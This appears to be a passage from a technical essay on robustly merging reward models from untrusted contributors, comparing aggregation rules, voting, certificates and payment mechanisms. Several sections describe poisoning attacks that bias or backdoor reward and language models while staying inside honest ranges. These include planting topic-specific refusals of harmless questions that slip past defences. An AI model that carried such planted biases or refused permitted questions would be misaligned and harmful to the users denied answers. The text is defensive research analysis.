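| Geometric median | Just under half of the weight | Nothing | $nd$ per pass, for several passes | 1.1 |
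| Krum | 1 in 5, 2 in 7, 48 in 100 | $f$ | $n^2(d+\log n)$ | 1.1 |
| Multi-Krum | Lower than Krum's: 1 in 8 for $m=3$ | $f$ and $m$ | Up to $m$ times Krum's | 1.13 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | Just under half | $f$ | $n^2d$, plus the search over groups | 1.025 |
| Norm clipping, then mean | None, but it limits only the size of the output | $C$ | $nd$ | 1.22 |

The computation these rules require hardly matters when merging five models. Krum needs ten pairwise distances, which take very little work compared with training a policy.

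### How far one attacker can move the result

A breakdown point shows when a rule fails completely, but a merger also needs to know how much damage is possible before that. Farhadkhani and colleagues measure this with a coefficient $\lambda$. A rule $F$ has coefficient $\lambda$ if, for any set $S$ of $n-f$ contributions that might be the honest ones,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar x_S\| \;\le\; \lambda \max_{i,j \in S}\|x_i - x_j\|$$

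The output then differs from the honest average $\bar x_S$ by at most $\lambda$ times the honest spread. No rule can have a $\lambda$ below $f/(n-f)$. The table below applies their formulas to the case where one contributor in five is an attacker, first for single scores and then for long lists of parameters.

| Rule | $\lambda$ for scores | $\lambda$ for parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0.25 | 0.25 |
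| Trimmed mean | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Median | 0.63 | 2.50 |
| Geometric median | 0.63 | 2.03 |
| Krum (slightly modified) | 2.15 | 2.15 |

These are worst-case bounds on the error, and typical errors are smaller. In the example, the honest scores span 0.6, so the trimmed mean must lie within 0.15 of the honest average, and its actual error is 0.11. For scores, no rule has a better guarantee than the trimmed mean, provided $f$ is correct.

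The ranking of rules changes when merging parameters instead of scores, because a rule that works on each parameter separately can be slightly wrong in all of them at once. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) recommends the median and trimmed mean as simple and fast but notes that they scale poorly to high dimensions. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) puts their worst-case error at $\sqrt d$ times the best achievable, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For 7 billion parameters, that is a factor of about 84,000. Merging scores avoids this penalty because each score is a single number ($d=1$).

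### Applying the rules to weights

A parameter-by-parameter median of five reward models may take one parameter from the first contributor and the next from the fourth, which produces a model that nobody trained. Suppose part of a network multiplies three parameters, and their values in three models are (1, 1, 4), (1, 4, 1) and (4, 1, 1). Each model computes 4, but the median model has (1, 1, 1) and computes 1, and the mean model has (2, 2, 2) and computes 8. In practice, WARM's experiments showed that starting from one base model keeps the parameters close enough for averaging to work, but the experiments didn't test medians.

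The median's one real advantage is that, in the two-layer model used earlier, it completely removes a feature that only one contributor in five has learned. The median of 0, 0, 0, 0 and $s$ is zero for any $s$, so scaling up doesn't help the attacker. Splitting the backdoor between two models doesn't help either. But the median also removes honest specialist knowledge in the same way. If five contributors each changed a different fifth of the parameters, the median task vector would be zero and the merged model would be the unchanged base model.

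Krum returns one contributor's whole model, which is certain to work but loses the benefit of merging. Krum also makes a mistake more harmful. If the most central model happens to be poisoned, it gets a coefficient of 1 instead of the 0.2 it would get in a plain average, and even ordinary backdoors work at a coefficient of 1.

*Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (2025) proves that Krum's error relative to the geometric median is unbounded even when nobody attacks. This is less serious than it sounds, because the paper measures the error as a ratio whose denominator is zero when there are no attackers, so any difference counts as infinite.

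The more serious difficulty is that Krum, the geometric median and minimum-diameter averaging all depend on honest models being close to one another. Krum's proof states how close. The typical distance of an honest contribution from the honest average, multiplied by a factor $\eta$, must be smaller than the length of that average. With $h = n-f$ honest contributors,

$$\eta^2 = 2h + \frac{2f\,\big[h-2+f(h-1)\big]}{h-f-2}$$

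With one attacker among five contributors, $\eta^2$ is 18, so the typical cosine similarity between two honest task vectors would have to be above 18/19, or about 0.95. Zhang, Chi and colleagues measured 0.042 between image classifiers for different tasks. Reward models for one assistant should be more alike than that, but 0.95 seems high for models trained on different people's preferences.

When the condition fails badly, the rules can't separate good models from bad ones. For example, five task vectors of equal length at right angles to one another are all the same distance apart, so the geometric median equals the plain mean and Krum has a five-way tie. If one contributor changed the base model less than the rest did, Krum selects that contributor's model because it is closer to the others, whether or not it is any good. Someone merging weights should therefore compute the pairwise similarities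 between task vectors before choosing one of these rules. If the similarities are all near zero, it is better to keep the models separate and combine their scores.

### Putting scores on a common scale

The median and Krum discount outlying scores, but an honest reward model's scores can be outliers just because they are on a different scale. If one honest model's scores run from −20 to 20 and the others' from −1 to 1, the wide one is nearly always at an extreme, so it has almost as little effect on the median as an attacker's model would. Offsets that vary by prompt do similar damage, as in the earlier example where they reversed a two-to-one preference. Whoever merges the models therefore has to put the scores on a common scale first, and an attacker can target that step too.

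Letting contributors supply their own scaling constants is the weakest option. Computing one constant from all contributors' scores is only slightly better. In the example, the standard deviation of the four honest scores is 0.22, and adding the attacker's 9.0 raises it to 3.20. Dividing by 3.20 would make honest differences about 15 times smaller relative to the drift penalty, so the policy would learn much less from them.

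Standardising each model's scores separately on each prompt, as *DARC* does, is safer because it also limits how much influence one model can have. With $N$ candidate answers, no standardised score can exceed $\sqrt{N-1}$. An attacker reaches this limit by giving one answer a high score and all the others the same low score. With 16 candidates, the favoured answer gets 3.87 and the others get −0.26, a gap of 4.13.

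A plain average needs more protection than that. In the earlier calculation with five contributors and $\beta = 0.1$, a bonus of 4.13 from one contributor raises the probability of an answer from 0.1% to about 80%. If the merge also uses a median or trimmed mean, the attacker can only move the result within the range of the honest scores, however large the bonus is.

Two variations look like improvements but weaken the cap:

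- Constants measured once, on a calibration set, don't restrain a backdoored model. It can behave normally during calibration and return any number it likes when the trigger appears.
- Dividing by the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that ignores outliers, removes the cap altogether. An attacker can score most answers almost identically, so that the measured spread is close to zero and the one remaining score becomes enormous.

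The merger could also replace scores with ranks. Contributors can't inflate ranks, and differences in their scoring scales have no effect, but ranking discards how much better one answer is than another.

### Voting on pairs

If each model only has to say which of two answers to the same prompt it scores higher, no scaling is necessary, because offsets and scales cancel within each model. A majority vote among the models also comes with a guarantee that is easy to check. If $a$ models prefer answer A and $b$ prefer answer B, with $a > b$, then A still wins after $c$ of its votes change sides as long as

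$$a - c > b + c, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c < \frac{a-b}{2}$$

Suppose seven reward models vote between responses A and B, and A wins 5 to 2. If one vote switches to B, A still wins 4 to 3, but if two switch, B wins 4 to 3. Changing the result therefore takes at least two malicious contributors, whatever trigger, bias or amplification they use, because each controls only one vote.

The guarantee holds only if each contributor influences just one model. When contributors send preference data, the merger can divide them into groups, train one reward model per group and let the models vote. Li and colleagues describe an existing method of this kind, FLCert, which trains several models on separate groups of contributors and combines their predictions. Merging the models' weights before the vote would invalidate the guarantee.

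How many comparisons a majority vote protects depends on how often honest models agree. Suppose seven honest models each pick the better answer 75% of the time, about the accuracy of Rando and Tramèr's models on ordinary pairs, and make their errors independently. The majority is right on 93% of pairs. It stays right on 76% if any one vote is changed, and on 44% if any two are. Real reward models share many errors, so these figures probably overstate accuracy.

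Votes don't directly give a score for policy training, but the merger can use them to label pairs and then train a new reward model, or a policy through DPO. Majority preferences can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so ranking a longer list needs another rule, such as counting wins. The guarantee applies to one comparison at a time, and a contributor can still decide every comparison that the others leave nearly tied, which for an investment product could be most of them.

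Working answer by answer also helps when several contributors are dishonest in different ways. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) considers attackers that corrupt different positions in different contributions, so that no contribution is clean. It proves that a rule which returns one of its inputs, as Krum does, can't withstand this. If each of seven companies promoted its own product, Krum would have to pick one company's model. Whichever company's product an answer promoted, a median or a vote would still include six models without that bias.

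### Guarantees when contributors supply preference data

When contributors pool their preferences, whoever merges them trains the reward model and can build protection into the training. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who sees the model after every update and chooses the next poisoned example accordingly. It assumes that each new example is poisoned with a fixed probability, and proves an upper bound, called a certificate, on the attacker's long-run average success.

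The training step shows why such a ceiling exists. For a linear model with parameters $\theta$, learning rate $\eta$ and regularisation strength $\sigma$,

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\sigma\eta)\,\theta_t + \eta\, z_t \quad\text{if } \theta_t^\top z_t \le 1, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = (1-\sigma\eta)\,\theta_t \quad\text{otherwise}$$

Here $z_t$ combines an example's features with its label and has length at most 1, so one example can move the parameters by at most $\eta$. Regularisation also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, so the effect of poison can't grow without limit. The researchers choose $\eta$ and $\sigma$ to balance accuracy on clean data against the strength of the certificate.

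Bose and colleagues applied this method to reward learning on HelpSteer, a public set of answers rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Badly chosen settings left the reward model vulnerable, and the settings their method selected had lower certified worst cases. The reward model was only a linear layer on top of features from BERT, an older language model, and they leave deep networks to future work. The certificate bounds an average loss, so a reward model could satisfy it and still favour one brand, unless whoever merges the models computes the certificate with answers about that brand as the target.

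*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem, in which labellers lie to pull the policy towards their own preferences. It proves that one such labeller can make an existing method's policy almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, the labeller exaggerates a preference about a feature that is irrelevant to everyone, which is close to the investment seller's position.

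One remedy for dishonest labelling is to fit a separate reward model for each labeller, take the median of every parameter, and train the policy on the least favourable median that the uncertainty in the data allows. The gain from lying then shrinks as labellers provide more comparisons. However, with $k$ labellers, any method that removes the incentive to lie entirely can provably deliver, in the worst case, no more than $1/k$ of the best achievable average benefit.

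The median of parameters makes sense here because the reward models are linear and share one fixed set of features, so each parameter means the same thing in every model. Someone who merges larger reward models could achieve this by freezing the shared base model and letting contributors train only the last layer. Averaging weights would then be exactly the same as averaging scores, and an attacker couldn't teach the model to detect a new trigger. Honest contributors couldn't teach it new features either, so accuracy would probably suffer.

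### Tests on language models

FedLNS is the most useful recent comparison because it tests five of these approaches on the same language models. Li and colleagues trained three small models from scratch over 200 federated rounds, with 20 of the 200 contributors taking part in each round. Malicious contributors trained on random words in place of the correct ones.

Their own method uses only the normalisation layers, small sets of parameters that rescale signals throughout the network. It compares each contributor's changes to these parameters with a record of everyone's latest changes, using medians so that outliers have little effect. A clustering step then determines whether the round's participants form one group or two. If there are two, the server drops the more unusual group and averages the rest.

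The table gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Contributors in these runs had different kinds of data. FLAME is an older defence that combines clustering, clipping and added noise.

| Rule | GPT-style, no attack | GPT-style, 40% malicious | BERT-style, no attack | BERT-style, 40% malicious | LLaMA-style, no attack | LLaMA-style, 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
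| Plain averaging | 1,211 | 1,596 | 576 | 732 | 215 | 289 |
| Norm clipping | 1,916 | 2,811 | 923 | 1,534 | 246 | 341 |
| Median | 1,350 | 1,821 | 950 | 1,047 | 222 | 260 |
| Trimmed mean | 1,226 | 1,819 | 691 | 1,033 | 216 | 260 |
| Multi-Krum | 1,225 | 1,580 | 691 | 804 | 216 | 233 |
| FLAME | 1,360 | 1,638 | 710 | 964 | 243 | 269 |
| FedLNS | 1,226 | 1,287 | 644 | 658 | 216 | 220 |

The median and trimmed mean did worse than plain averaging on two of the three models, and norm clipping did worse on all three. The median also lowered accuracy when nobody was attacking, most of all on the BERT-style model. Multi-Krum was the best of the classic rules, but it clearly beat plain averaging only on the LLaMA-style model, even though the researchers gave it the true share of malicious contributors.

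FedLNS had the lowest perplexity under attack in every column. Its lead over the next-best rule was 5.7% to 18.6% here, and 3.9% to 11.6% when all contributors had similar data. On the BERT-style model, however, it beat plain averaging by less than the variation between repeated runs.

The sampling explains part of the classic rules' poor results. With 80 malicious contributors among 200 and only 20 drawn per round, nearly a quarter of the rounds had at least half malicious participants, which is past the median's breakdown point. Krum's condition allows 8 attackers in 20, and about 40% of the rounds had more. Anyone who samples contributors should apply the breakdown point to each sample and leave a wide margin.

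These tests measured general damage from crude sabotage, using perplexity, which would hardly change if a backdoor got through. Li and colleagues also assumed that no attacker uses several identities or imitates honest changes to the normalisation layers, and they tested no reward models. FedLNS needs a long record, and in the main experiments it started only after half of the contributors had taken part, so it is no use to someone with five finished reward models.

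### A rule for each kind of merge

For combining separate scores, the proofs support using the trimmed mean when whoever merges the models can set an upper bound on the number of attackers, and the median when they can't. For combining weights, the guarantees are weaker and depend on how similar the honest models are. None of these rules stops an attacker whose model differs from the honest models no more than they differ from one another.

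| Contributors | Separate scores | Finished models to merge into one | Preference data or federated updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No rule can tell which to trust; add a reward model of the merger's own | Don't merge | Add trusted data |
| 3 or 4 | Median, against one attacker | Keep the models separate and use the median score | Train one reward model per contributor and use the median score |
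| 5 or 6 | Trimmed mean against one attacker, or median against two | Minimum-diameter averaging if the models are similar, otherwise keep them separate | One reward model per contributor, then trimmed mean or median |
| 7 to 20 | The same, or votes on pairs where each comparison needs a guarantee | Minimum-diameter averaging or an equally weighted geometric median, if the models are similar | An odd number of groups, with one reward model each, then votes on pairs |
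| Hundreds, over many rounds | Median over a random sample large enough to keep attackers well below half | Geometric median, especially with secure aggregation | Multi-Krum, or screening such as FedLNS before averaging, with a separate test for backdoors |

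## Where robust rules fail: small biases and honest disagreement

An attacker can bias the merged reward model without breaking a robust aggregation rule. As long as attackers are in the minority, the median stays within the range of the honest scores, but a planted preference can fit inside that range. Honest contributors can also look like attackers when they know something the others don't.

### A bounded error can still pay

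The four honest scores used earlier (0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3) have a median of 1.05. A fifth report just above 1.3 moves the median to 1.1, and one just below 0.7 moves it to 1.0. This shift of 0.05 is smaller than the difference between any two of the honest scores. But the attacker always pushes in the direction it wants, whereas an honest fifth contributor would score some answers too high and others too low.

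Suppose the honest models give these same four scores to each of two answers, one of which recommends the investment product from the running example. The attacker reports whichever scores between 0.7 and 1.3 best serve its goal, so none of them stands out. The last column of the table assumes a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ and a policy that would otherwise recommend the product in 20% of its answers about investments.

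| Rule | Recommendation's merged score | Other answer's merged score | Gap | Recommendation rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 40% |
| Mean | 1.08 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 45% |
| Trimmed mean (one from each end) | 1.13 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 65% |
| Krum, leaving ties aside | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 83% |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 1.18 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 83% |

Three of the four robust rules do worse here than the plain mean. The mean limits the attacker to one fifth of the influence, as long as the attacker stays in the honest range. With the trimmed mean, a false report at one end of that range also removes an honest score at the other end. The rule drops the honest 0.7 when the attacker reports 1.3, and the honest 1.3 when the attacker reports 0.7. Krum can even adopt 1.3 as the merged score, because it favors reports that are close to each other and the attacker's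 1.3 matches an honest one.

The attackers' leverage grows with honest disagreement. Suppose there are many contributors, a share $\alpha$ of them malicious, and the honest scores for an answer follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If all the attackers report high scores, the median moves up by

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion of a normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. The shift is $0.14\sigma$ with 10% attackers, $0.32\sigma$ with 20% and $0.97\sigma$ with 40%. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 20% attackers, raising one answer and lowering another opens a gap of 0.32. At $\beta = 0.1$ that multiplies the odds by about 24, enough to take a recommendation from 1% of answers to about 20%. If the honest models agreed exactly, $\sigma$ would be zero and the attackers would gain nothing.

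### Attacks inside the honest range

Researchers in federated learning found this weakness soon after the first robust rules appeared. In *A Little Is Enough*, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) had the malicious workers all report the same value, slightly to one side of the honest average but close enough to it that a few honest workers would report values even further out. Those few and the attackers together form a majority, so the median has to fall on their side. The attackers don't need to see anyone else's data, because they can estimate the honest spread well enough from their own.

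The table shows their results on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. About 20% of the 51 workers tried to ruin the classifier in the first test, and about 24% tried to plant a backdoor in the second. The Bulyan rule selects contributions with Krum and then takes a kind of trimmed mean.

| Rule | Accuracy lost, as a share of the original | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 7.3% |
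| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% |

The order matches the worked example. But plain averaging isn't safe, because a stronger version of the backdoor attack succeeded against it every time on handwritten digits.

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, tailored their attacks to the aggregation rule. In each round, the attacker estimates which way each parameter will move and pushes it the other way. With 20 of 100 devices malicious and no access to the honest devices' data, the attack raised a digit classifier's error rate from 11% to 75% under Krum, from 6% to 28% under the median and from 6% to 14% under the trimmed mean. Random changes drawn from the spread of the honest models had almost no effect, so the damage came from pushing in a consistent direction. For the median and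 trimmed mean, the error also rose as the devices' data became more varied, which the researchers attribute to diverse honest models leaving more room for an attack.

Both studies used small classifiers and mostly tested attacks meant to make them useless. Someone merging reward models would notice that kind of damage. A seller who wants to promote a product needs a smaller change, which should be harder to notice.

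### Later replies: running averages and bucketing

One defense is to use each contributor's past updates, because a small bias that always points the same way adds up over many rounds, while random noise in honest updates cancels out. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) have each contributor send a running average of its updates, known as worker momentum. This shrinks the noise that an attacker can hide in, but not lasting differences between contributors. For those, they propose bucketing, in which the server puts contributions into random groups, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages.

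They tested bucketing against a *mimic* attack, where malicious contributors simply copy one honest contributor and so give its data too much weight. No filter can single out the copies by their content, because an honest party sent the same thing. With 5 of 25 contributors malicious, each honest one holding different digits, and groups of two, accuracy changed as follows:

| Rule | Without bucketing | With bucketing |
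|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Centred clipping | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Geometric median | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Median | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Krum | 37.3% | 53.2% |

However, grouping lets one malicious contribution corrupt its whole group. *Fixing by Mixing* points out that groups of size $s$ can multiply the malicious share by $s$, and that an unlucky grouping may not reduce the differences between contributions. The paper instead replaces each contribution with an average of its nearest neighbours, which estimated the honest average more accurately in its tests.

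Neither random grouping nor history from earlier rounds helps much in a small merge. If seven contributors include two attackers and their models are randomly split into three pairs and a single, the attackers land in different groups six times out of seven. Two of the four group averages then include an attacker's model, which is too many for the median to withstand. Someone merging finished models also has no earlier rounds to draw on, and only one random grouping rather than hundreds whose errors could even out.

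### Refusals that robust rules let through

In a more recent attack, *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) trained language models to refuse harmless questions about a chosen topic, such as a political party, or from a chosen group, such as lawyers. The planted preference is hard to notice because the attack needs no special trigger word and the refusals look like ordinary caution.

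In their federated tests, ten contributors fine-tuned Llama 2 7B over 30 rounds, sending only LoRA updates. With one malicious contributor, the merged model refused 58.75% of questions on the target topics, or 66.25% if the attacker also changed its training objective to emphasise refusals. It refused fewer than 10% of questions on other topics. With two malicious contributors, the researchers tried four defences, using questions about the US Democratic Party as the target:

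| Defence | Refusals on the target topic, poisoned data only | Refusals with a changed objective as well |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 95% | 98% |
| Multi-Krum | 92% | 96% |
| FreqFed, which clusters updates by their frequency components | 94% | 97% |
| Mesas, which applies several statistical tests | 93% | 96% |
| AlignIns, which checks the direction of each update | 91% | 94% |

Multi-Krum can tolerate two poisoned contributions in ten when it averages only a few contributions, but it lowered refusals by just two or three points. The models' helpfulness and safety scores barely changed.

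Al Mamun and colleagues explain this by how little the model has to change. A safety-trained model already knows how to refuse, so the attacker only has to make refusal more likely on one topic. If the model refuses with probability $p$ and the attacker wants probability $q$, the smallest possible KL divergence from the original model is

$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

This formula gives 3.8 for raising refusals from 1% to 90%. It gives 12.1 for raising a kind of answer from one in a million to 90%, and more if the attacker also wants to change which answers of that kind appear. The measurements agreed with this account. Under Multi-Krum, the poisoned updates were closer to the previous round's merged model than the honest updates were, whereas updates that taught the model to answer harmful requests were farther away. A rule that favours central contributions can therefore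 favour poisoned updates over honest ones.

These contributors trained the language model itself, and nobody seems to have tried the same attack through a merged reward model. The attack would probably suit a merged reward model, because many reward models already give refusals high scores on some prompts. The policy also already produces refusals, so training could reinforce them without the policy first having to produce a rare answer.

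### Why the submissions can't settle who is honest

All of these attacks exploit differences among honest contributors. There is a simple argument that no merging rule, however clever, can distinguish honest differences from dishonest ones.

Seven reward models compare two answers to a question about taking two medicines together. Five score the first answer 1 point higher, and two score the second answer 3 points higher. Perhaps those two contributors employ pharmacists, who know about an interaction that the others missed. Or perhaps they are colluding to promote a product that the second answer mentions. The argument then has four premises:

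1. The seven submissions could be exactly the same in both cases.
2. The merger's rule uses only the submissions.
3. A rule that receives the same input gives the same output (or, if it is randomised, the same probabilities).
4. The merger wants different outputs in the two cases.

The rule therefore gives an unwanted result in at least one case. Suppose the merger wants the average of the honest contributors. If all seven are honest, the average gap is $(5 \times 1 - 2 \times 3)/7 = -0.14$, which slightly favours the second answer. If the two who favour the second answer are attackers, the honest average is $+1$. These values are 1.14 apart, so any single output is at least 0.57 from the right value in one of the cases.

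More generally, let the suspicious contributors be a share $\delta$ of the total and let their gap differ from the others' by $D$. The two honest averages are $\delta D$ apart, so the squared error in the worse case is at least

$$\Big(\frac{\delta D}{2}\Big)^2 = \frac{\delta}{4(1-\delta)}\,\zeta^2, \qquad \zeta^2 = \delta(1-\delta)D^2$$

where $\zeta^2$ is the variance among contributors when all of them are honest. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a bound of the same order, $\delta\zeta^2$, for training a model in general. More computation doesn't reduce it, because the missing information isn't in the submissions.

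Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Vision Paper*, apply the point to preference training. In their example, updates from a community that genuinely distrusts medical institutions may be indistinguishable from those of an attacker spreading medical misinformation. They call telling the two apart "an open problem with no current solution". This admission carries some weight because they favour distributed training and expect most of its difficulties to be manageable.

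### Testing the premises

The third premise is just what it means to be a rule, but the other three are open to question.

*Identical submissions.* An attacker who only chooses the labels can avoid the traces that tampering with a model's weights may leave. The investment seller could label its data exactly as a sincere admirer of the product would and then train normally, which would produce an ordinary reward model of an admirer's preferences. This premise is strongest for biased preferences and weaker for backdoors, which few honest contributors would produce by accident.

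When contributors want different outputs, a merger may decide that the majority should prevail whether or not the minority is sincere. The rule then doesn't need to distinguish honest dissenters from attackers, but it overrides the preferences of honest minorities. There may also be no real conflict. Karimireddy and colleagues show that their bound disappears if one model can satisfy every honest contributor at once. Honest updates then become more alike as training proceeds, and a persistent dissenter stands out. That could apply when contributors know about different subjects, since a large enough reward model can learn them all, but not when honest people rank the same two answers in opposite orders, because no model can fit both rankings.

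*Only the submissions.* This is the premise that a merger can do most about, and there are three main kinds of outside information.

Trusted data helps if it covers the disputed comparisons. The merger could draw 20 of them at random and ask independent pharmacists to judge them. Suppose real specialists would be right on 80% of such comparisons and the colluding pair on 40%. If the merger sides with the minority only when the pharmacists agree with it at least 13 times, it accepts real specialists 97% of the time and the colluding pair 2% of the time. But an attacker can answer every medical question properly and lie only about its product, so the sample has to include answers that mention the product. If the disagreement is about taste, the pharmacists can't say who is right, and the merger has to decide whose preferences should count.

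Filtering contributions with general validation data is less reliable. Fang and colleagues tried removing contributions that raised the merged model's loss on held-out examples. This worked against attacks designed for the trimmed mean, but not against those designed for Krum.

Verified identity shows whether two contributors are separate parties. If the merger also has good reason to believe there is at most one attacker, then when two independent contributors share an unusual view, at least one of them is honest. But verification doesn't reveal motives, and the investment seller could be a properly registered company.

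A contributor's record of past reliability helps settle a disputed question when the earlier questions were similar and somebody checked the answers. It also gives the contributor something to lose. But an attacker can behave well until the record is worth exploiting, and correct answers about grammar are weak evidence of reliability on investments.

Jiang and colleagues suggest comparing updates with those of a few trusted contributors, and checking proposed preferences against known safe behaviour on safe prompts. They also suggest excluding anyone whose preferences are more than a set distance from a shared starting point, on the assumption that all honest preferences lie within it. None of these methods removes the ambiguity between attacks and honest disagreement. For example, a distance limit rejects honest people with very unusual views and admits any attacker who stays inside it.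 The paper's small experiments concern other problems and include no attackers.

### What honest minorities lose

In the medicine example, the median gap is $+1$, the same as if the two pharmacists' models had agreed with everyone else or had never been submitted. The plain mean is $-0.14$, which narrowly favors the pharmacists' judgment. The same property that lets a median withstand two attackers among seven contributors also makes it discard knowledge that only two of them have.

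The trimmed mean makes the choice explicit. If the merger drops one value from each end, one pharmacist's value remains and the merged gap is $+0.2$. If it drops two, neither pharmacist's value remains and the gap returns to $+1$. Trimming enough values to guard against a given number of attackers therefore also means ignoring an honest minority of up to that size.

Robust rules can lose a lot of accuracy even when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 20 honest contributors who held different digits, some much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the median 80.4%. The robust rules had in effect learned the two or three most common digits and ignored the rest. When the contributors had similar data, every rule scored at least 97.7%. Grouping contributions in pairs before applying the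 rules recovered much of the loss, raising the median's accuracy to 95.6%.

These averages also understate what a minority loses, because rare cases count for little in them. A reward model could lose one contributor's knowledge of drug interactions and still score very well on a general test set.

People merging reward models can recruit specialists if they know they need specialist judgement. With three independent medical contributors, they can use the median of those three scores on medical questions and the median of all contributors' scores on other questions. The specialists then determine the medical scores, and one dishonest specialist can't control them. But two malicious specialists could, whereas controlling a median of seven takes four. This arrangement makes it more important to check credentials and to have a sound method for deciding which questions are medical.

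### Making it pointless to lie

Because the merger can't tell who is honest, another line of work tries to make honesty each contributor's best choice. It assumes contributors are self-interested rather than destructive. They have real preferences about the policy's answers and will misreport them if that produces a policy they like better. A method is *strategyproof* if no contributor can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

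A small example from Kleine Buening and colleagues shows that averaging isn't strategyproof. Two contributors each care about one feature of an answer. Answer A has half a unit of each feature, while answer B has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second.

| | Value to contributor 1 | Value to contributor 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

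With honest reports, A wins. If contributor 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as it likes the first, its reported value for A drops to zero. The reported totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so B wins. Contributor 1 gains 0.25 units and contributor 2 loses.

As noted earlier, one contributor can even make the policy almost worthless by exaggerating. The others all benefit mildly from answer A, while the liar benefits very slightly from B, which also has a lot of a feature that nobody values. B wins once the liar claims to value that feature as strongly as all the others together value A. Collecting more comparisons doesn't prevent this, even with unlimited data.

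A strategyproof rule, which removes the incentive completely, can leave $k$ contributors with only $1/k$ of the best average benefit. The proof treats reward learning as an election and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting. Under the theorem, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or choose between only two fixed options, though randomised rules can mix these two types. If one of five contributors has a favourite answer that is worthless to the other four, who all share a different favourite, a rule that follows that one contributor delivers one unit of benefit in total, when almost four were possible. If all five favourites differ but everyone likes the same second choice nearly as much, the shortfall approaches a factor of five.

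The *pessimistic median*, which takes the median of each reward parameter, avoids this limit by adding assumptions and settling for approximate strategyproofness. The main assumption is that a policy can have more or less of each feature independently of the others, so the merger can decide on each feature separately. A contributor who wants more of a feature then can't change the decision by exaggerating, because either the median already favours more, or the contributor is already above the median and a stronger claim doesn't move it.

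Estimation error spoils this slightly, since a misleading report might tip a median that is close to zero. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per contributor, Kleine Buening and colleagues bound the gain from lying and the policy's shortfall from the best average benefit, up to constants and logarithms, by

$$\text{gain} \lesssim \kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{shortfall} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^{*} k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

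Here $\kappa$ measures how well a contributor's comparisons cover all the policies that might result, and $\kappa^*$ is the same measure for the best policy alone, taking the largest value across contributors. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the possible gain. The first term of the shortfall comes from using a median instead of a mean, and it shrinks only as contributors are added. With five or seven contributors, it may well be too large for the guarantee to be of much use. It disappears if everyone has the same preferences, but in that case there is little to aggregate.

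The assumptions are also hard to meet for language models. The rewards must be linear in known features, and features of text are rarely independent. For example, making an answer more detailed usually makes it longer.

### Charging for influence

Payments can remove the incentive to lie without these restrictions on features. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that trains one policy for several paying groups. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The company maximises the groups' total benefit minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without payments, a group can nearly always gain by lying, for instance by understating how much it likes its least favourite answer.

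Their solution extends the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from auction theory, in which each participant pays for the harm it causes the others. Let $W_{-i}(\theta)$ be the training objective for policy $\theta$ without group $i$'s benefit, and let $\theta^*$ be the policy trained on all the reports. Group $i$ pays

$$p_i = \max_{\theta} W_{-i}(\theta) - W_{-i}(\theta^*)$$

Under this rule, if both contributors in the two-contributor example report honestly, A wins, ignoring the drift penalty. Contributor 2 would have had A anyway, so contributor 1 pays nothing and keeps its benefit of 0.5. If contributor 1 lies, B wins and contributor 2 loses 0.5. Contributor 1 then pays 0.5 for a benefit of 0.75, which leaves it with 0.25, half of what it would have kept by reporting honestly.

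Sun and colleagues prove that, with the charge, honest reporting is each group's best choice whatever the others do, and that no honest group pays more than the policy is worth to it. If measurement error changes each reward by at most $\epsilon$, a group of $w$ members can gain no more than $2w\epsilon$ by misreporting its reward model. In tests with Llama 2 7B and two groups, a group gained from exaggerating its size or preferences only without the charge. The tests covered only these two simple kinds of lie, and the final policy was chosen from a fixed set of merged policies.

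Computing the charges takes one additional training run per group, each leaving that group out. The company can reduce this computation by reusing checkpoints from the main run, but this weakens the guarantee. Alternatively, it can stop the additional runs early, which preserves the guarantee but can produce negative charges.

| | Pessimistic median | Payments |
|---|---|---|
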